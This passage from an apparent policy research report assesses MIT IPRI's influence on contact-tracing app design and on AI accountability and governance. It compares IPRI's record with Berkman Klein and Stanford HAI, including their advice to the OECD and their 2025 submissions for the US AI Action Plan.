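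A change to the app's settings provides somewhat better evidence that the app worked. An October 2020 update made it send 2.9 times as many warnings per infected user, and an earlier study found that the app's estimated effect was 2.4 to 2.8 times as large afterward. That study estimated that the app reduced cases by 13 or 24 percent over the first three months, depending on the method.

American estimates are smaller. Elder and colleagues calculated that Washington State's system prevented about 64,000 cases in a year when the state recorded roughly 1.1 million. *Estimated Cases Averted by COVID-19 Digital Exposure Notification, Pennsylvania, USA* (Jeon, Rainisch and colleagues, 2023) found that every 1,000 warnings potentially prevented between 7 and 69 cases, a range too wide to show much about value for money. Staff of the health agencies that ran the apps helped to write all three evaluations.

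Critics of the private design thought it discarded useful information. Ramesh Raskar, who led a separate contact tracing project at MIT, told Morris that additional data, such as locations, could be used to map areas with high infection rates. The limits on data also made the apps harder to evaluate. Kendall and colleagues could not tell whether people who received a warning were infected unless those people later reported a test, and had little information on whether they stayed at home.

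In reply, Weitzner told CBS News that compulsion would be self-defeating because people forced to take part would try to hide, perhaps by wrapping their phones in foil. Tina White of Covid Watch warned that a central database could expose medical information. Her worry had some basis, because Singapore later gave its police access to the data from its centralised system.

The British figures support Weitzner only in part. Millions of people installed a voluntary app, but only 40 to 55 percent of users who reported a positive test agreed to let it warn their contacts. The number of users peaked at 18 million after some venues had to record their visitors and the app offered an easy way to check in, so convenience may have mattered at least as much as privacy. But asking for consent and keeping data on the phone are separate choices, so a centralised app that asked permission could have lost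 just as many warnings.

Unlike information accountability, PACT protected people mainly by never collecting the sensitive data, which left much less to misuse. Canetti and colleagues acknowledged that only law and good professional practice could make sure that consent was free, that nobody used the data for other purposes and that the system shut down when it was no longer needed.

### IPRI's share of the result

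MIT News listed CSAIL, Lincoln Laboratory and Massachusetts General Hospital among PACT's collaborators, but not IPRI. IPRI's link to the project was mainly Weitzner, one of PACT's three leaders. Lincoln Laboratory's engineers led work on the prototype and, shortly before the Apple and Google announcement, showed that iPhones and Android phones could pick up each other's chirps. The demonstration was useful even if Apple had already decided.

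The companies' decision affected government policy. White told Morris that it had slowed a push for a central infection database in the United States. *Contact Tracing Apps* (Opderbeck, 2022) recounts that researchers in Europe split over whether to centralise the data, that Apple and Google's software favoured the decentralised side, and that Germany chose a decentralised app after some debate. IPRI expects to influence policy by bringing technical options to officials, but Apple and Google, whose software runs most of the world's phones, largely decided which options officials had. The companies would probably have chosen the decentralised design without PACT, since many teams had reached the same design and some of them were talking to Apple early on.

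## AI accountability: MIT compared with Berkman Klein and Stanford HAI

AI accountability means being able to find out what an AI system did, judge it against a rule and hold someone responsible. It extends Weitzner's idea of information accountability, but an AI system's decisions are harder to explain than a log of who used which data. Engineers often can't say why a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, produced a particular output, so a regulator may have no explanation to check.

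CSAIL researchers worked on this problem in cars. When a person and a computer share the driving and the car crashes, the police, insurers and victims will want to know which was responsible. *The Car Can Explain!*, by Sussman and Kagal, describes software that works this out from the car's log. Their research continues a project they shared with Abelson and Weitzner.

The software first smooths out noise in the log and finds the moments when something changed, such as when the driver braked. It then compares the periods around those moments to see, for example, whether the car slowed after the braking. It produces a simple summary of the trip, with dangerous events marked. To explain a skid, the software uses the recorded forward and sideways acceleration and a geometric model of the car to work out how the forces on each wheel changed. If someone brakes hard in a bend, the explanation might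 be that weight moved to the front wheels and left the rear tyres with too little grip.

This explains the physics of the car but not the software that drives it. The log can show that the computer braked, but not why. Sussman and Kagal's group therefore also worked on monitors that compare the output of each part of the car with a store of common-sense knowledge. Such a monitor could flag a report from the camera system that a tree was crossing the road, but it would miss a plausible mistake.

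A newer MIT system, CW-Net, ties its explanations more closely to the car's decisions. According to MIT AeroAstro, the university's aeronautics department, CW-Net sits in the middle of the driving software and translates that software's calculations into concepts such as "close to cyclist". The software's last stage must use those concepts to choose what the car does next. Nothing connects CW-Net to IPRI.

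Even the older project belongs only loosely to IPRI. MIT CSAIL's project page, *The Car Can Explain!*, lists the work under the laboratory's Decentralized Information Group and does not mention IPRI. Neither CSAIL nor Sussman and Kagal name a regulator or carmaker that has used the explanations. The project's clearest result is the training of a researcher, Leilani Gilpin, who was the lead author of all ten publications on its list, including her 2020 doctoral thesis.

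### The OECD comes to MIT

IPRI's own role is much clearer in the AI Policy Congress, which it held on 15 January 2019 with the Quest for Intelligence, an MIT research programme. MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future* reported 25 speakers on seven panels, including two former White House chiefs of staff. The most important guests were probably experts advising the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that then had 36 member countries and was preparing AI principles.

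The experts did meet at MIT that week. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places the third of their four meetings there, back to back with the Congress. The World Privacy Forum, which had a delegate in the group, gives the dates as 15 to 17 January in its notice *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate*. The OECD thanks IPRI by name for hosting a meeting in its list of participants.

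Besides hosting the experts, IPRI gave them a half-day session, led by Abelson, in which they trained and tested a neural network themselves. Members of the group also presented their draft principles to people at the Congress, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Congress*. IPRI's model worked more or less as intended here, because people who were writing rules learned about the technology before they finished.

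One exchange at the Congress also shows what technical knowledge can add. Tom Price, a former health secretary in the Trump administration, said that removing identifying details from patient data was the key to progress. MIT researchers in the audience answered that truly anonymous patient data is virtually impossible. Weitzner suggested applying the information accountability approach by agreeing on which uses of the data to allow.

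The OECD adopted its Recommendation in May 2019, and a month later G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it. Under the OECD text, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the result using plain information about how the system reached it. Organisations should also make their systems traceable so that others can analyse the results.

These ideas are close to IPRI's, but it is hard to tell whether they came from IPRI. The experts arrived in January with a draft and planned to release the final version the next month. The group had more than 50 members, and the OECD lists only two invited experts from MIT. Comparing the January draft with the final text would be the best test, but even a change between the two could have come from someone else in the group.

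MIT also published policy briefs on AI governance in 2023, but they came from another part of the university. They don't belong in IPRI's record without evidence that IPRI worked on them.

### Berkman Klein and the $26 million initiative

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society also had two invited experts in the OECD group. Less cautious than MIT about its influence, the center reported that its guidance to the group resulted in the principles, which 42 countries adopted. Having two members in a group of more than 50 is no stronger evidence of influence for Harvard than for MIT.

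The claim appears in an evaluation of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which Berkman Klein ran with the MIT Media Lab from 2017 to 2022. The Media Lab is separate from CSAIL, so the initiative was not an IPRI project. It raised $26 million, including $10 million each from the investor Reid Hoffman and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. Hewlett, IPRI's founding funder, gave $1 million. About $23 million went to 39 grantees, including roughly $14.5 million to the two host centres.

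Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) evaluated the results for the consultancy Caribou Digital. They read more than 200 documents and carried out 30 interviews, all but two with grantees or the host centres. Only eight of the 37 grantees they surveyed replied. The initiative had no explicit theory of change, so they reconstructed one afterwards and judged the work against it.

They found more than 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. One in four grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or company practice, though most of these links were self-reported. Berkman Klein and the Media Lab, for example, urged Massachusetts legislators to look harder at software that assesses defendants before trial, and reported that the legislators changed their bill accordingly.

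The most convincing case came from another grantee, the Oxford Internet Institute. Its researchers wrote a paper on measuring discrimination by AI systems. Amazon added a test based on it to software for its cloud customers, then published an article crediting the paper. This is much better evidence than a grantee's report because the credit comes from the organisation that made the change. IPRI has no comparable case in AI.

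Etulain and colleagues also found that the initiative had not produced sustained collaboration between Berkman Klein and the Media Lab, although the two centres are in the same city. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes money and a shared project will bring lawyers and technologists together.

### Two answers to the White House

In early 2025 the American government issued a request for information, a public call for written advice, before drawing up an AI Action Plan. CSAIL and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) both answered, but the two groups of computer scientists saw the problem very differently.

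IPRI posted MIT CSAIL's *AI action plan recommendations* on its website, but the document mentions neither IPRI nor Weitzner, so it is unclear how much of it they wrote. They may have been involved, since CSAIL recommended partnerships through groups such as its own Future of Data initiative, which Weitzner co-directs.

CSAIL's first request was for more basic research. It also wanted the country to aim for "Artificial Super Intelligence", meaning AI that goes beyond today's systems, reasons about cause and effect and understands the physical world. It preferred to regulate AI through existing laws for industries such as health care and finance, which apply whether or not a company uses AI. It asked for enough money to enforce these laws and for research on privacy technology that lets people analyse sensitive data with less risk of identifying anyone.

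HAI started from a different complaint, that governments lack reliable information about what AI systems can do and what harm they cause. In *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), it proposed making developers disclose more about how they build their models and the risks. It wanted a system for reporting harmful incidents, like those in medicine and cybersecurity. It also asked for legal protection, or "safe harbors", for outside researchers who test models in good faith, including a promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute them.

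The administration published its plan in July 2025. The copy held by the policy archive AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes basic research, retraining for workers and a programme to understand how AI models work internally, all of which CSAIL had requested. The plan also supports open models and the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data, as HAI had asked.

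The plan adopts neither group's most distinctive advice. It does not set a goal of superintelligence, impose a general duty on developers to disclose information, or give outside testers legal protection, although it proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. Its section on incidents covers preparing government and industry to respond to failures, which is narrower than the reporting system HAI wanted.

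The administration and CSAIL agree only partly on sectoral law. The administration said regulators should explore using AI evaluations when applying existing law, which is close to CSAIL's position. But it also told agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, while CSAIL had asked for stable rules and more resources to enforce them.

The overlaps can't prove influence. Almost any university would ask for basic research and worker retraining, and the research resource already had a pilot programme. CSAIL's submission also includes a notice allowing the government to reuse its contents without attribution, so even a sentence copied into the plan would have gone uncredited.

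### Two weak points in CSAIL's evidence

CSAIL argued for basic research by saying that growth in the performance and efficiency of large language models was slowing. Estimates it cited later in the same document fit poorly with this claim. By those estimates, better algorithms had doubled the effective computing power of language models every eight months, improving it more than twice as fast as hardware did. CSAIL also wrote that the pace of such improvements had "escalated dramatically" in recent years.

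Progress later in 2025 also went against the claim, as new language models continued to make large gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do. These gains show that a slowdown was a poor basis for long-term policy, even if CSAIL was right about the months before March 2025. CSAIL didn't need the claim to make its case for public research, since it could have argued just as well that fast progress makes research more urgent.

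The other problem is a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, about scientists who used AI to discover materials. CSAIL cited it twice, once as evidence that AI was raising productivity and once to show that workers who were good at judging the AI's suggestions gained most. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. CSAIL could hardly have known this when it made its submission in March. Another study supports the productivity claim, but the paper was CSAIL's only example of a skill that AI makes more valuable.

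These mistakes matter more for IPRI than they would for a campaign group, because sound technical advice is all IPRI offers policymakers.

### Is sectoral law enough?

CSAIL wrote very little about severe risks from advanced AI. It said that powerful models might reach malicious actors, suggested research on ways to limit what models can do, and added that no form of licensing would stop a determined adversary. This is too little for a document that makes superintelligence a national goal, even though CSAIL defines the word fairly modestly.

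The administration, though keen to remove regulation, went further in its plan, which called for government evaluations of whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, listed this first among the sections he welcomed.

CSAIL was also weak on independent testing. It asked for better benchmarks and thought the government could bring researchers together to develop them, but it did not ask for outsiders to have a right to examine companies' models. This is a strange omission in advice linked to IPRI, because accountability in Weitzner's sense depends on somebody being able to check, and a company that controls all access to its model can choose who does.

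AI Now, a research institute that received money from the Berkman Klein and Media Lab initiative, has argued that relying on audits can entrench large technology firms. A big company can afford auditors more easily than a small rival can, and it can use a good result to defend its position. An audit may reveal that a model is biased, but it doesn't reduce the company's control over data and computing power. This objection applies at least as much to HAI's proposals as to CSAIL's.

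Sectoral regulation partly addresses this problem, because a regulator with authority over an industry can forbid a practice as well as inspect it. At the 2019 Congress, the economist Jason Furman gave the example of an insurer that uses AI to predict who will fall ill and refuses to cover them. An auditor could spend months checking whether the predictions are accurate and fair. Furman suggested that a law against refusing people for existing health conditions deals with the problem whatever method the insurer uses. At the same event, R. David Edelman, who ran an IPRI project on technology and national security, wondered whether "AI governance" was the right frame, since all governance might soon involve AI.

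This is persuasive for AI that a hospital, bank or carmaker uses, but less so for a model that nobody has released. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how badly designed experiments at AI companies in the summer of 2026 led to cyberattacks on firms such as Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were still in development, so sectoral regulators had no medical device or loan to examine. MacCarthy and Beier want legal rules for the development process.

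CSAIL had recommended relying on sectoral rules "unless they prove insufficient for AI-specific risks", and left open whether new laws were necessary. After the summer of 2026, it is hard to argue that the existing rules are sufficient.

### What each centre can show for its work

IPRI is a lawyer-led group in a computer science laboratory, and on AI it has reached policymakers mainly by meeting them. Berkman Klein is stronger in law and social science, and has used its larger AI budget for research, teaching materials and briefings, including four forums attended by staff from 36 state attorneys general's offices. HAI also trains congressional staff, but its distinctive strength is writing proposals detailed enough for a government to carry out.

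The research resource is the best example. HAI and Stanford Law School published a plan for it in October 2021, a federal task force set out how to build it in January 2023, and the Action Plan two years later proposed a permanent operation. Stanford can't claim all the credit, because Congress had ordered the task force before the 2021 plan came out. Still, anyone can compare the Stanford plan with what the government did, which they can't do with a conversation at a conference.

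The Congress is the only part of IPRI's AI record where it is clear both what IPRI produced and who used it. IPRI ran the event, and the OECD's experts learned from it and tried out their draft there. A policy followed, but IPRI's influence on it is uncertain, because the experts had done much of the drafting before they reached MIT, and dozens of governments, companies and other research groups also took part. For the 2025 submission, even IPRI's part in the writing is unknown.
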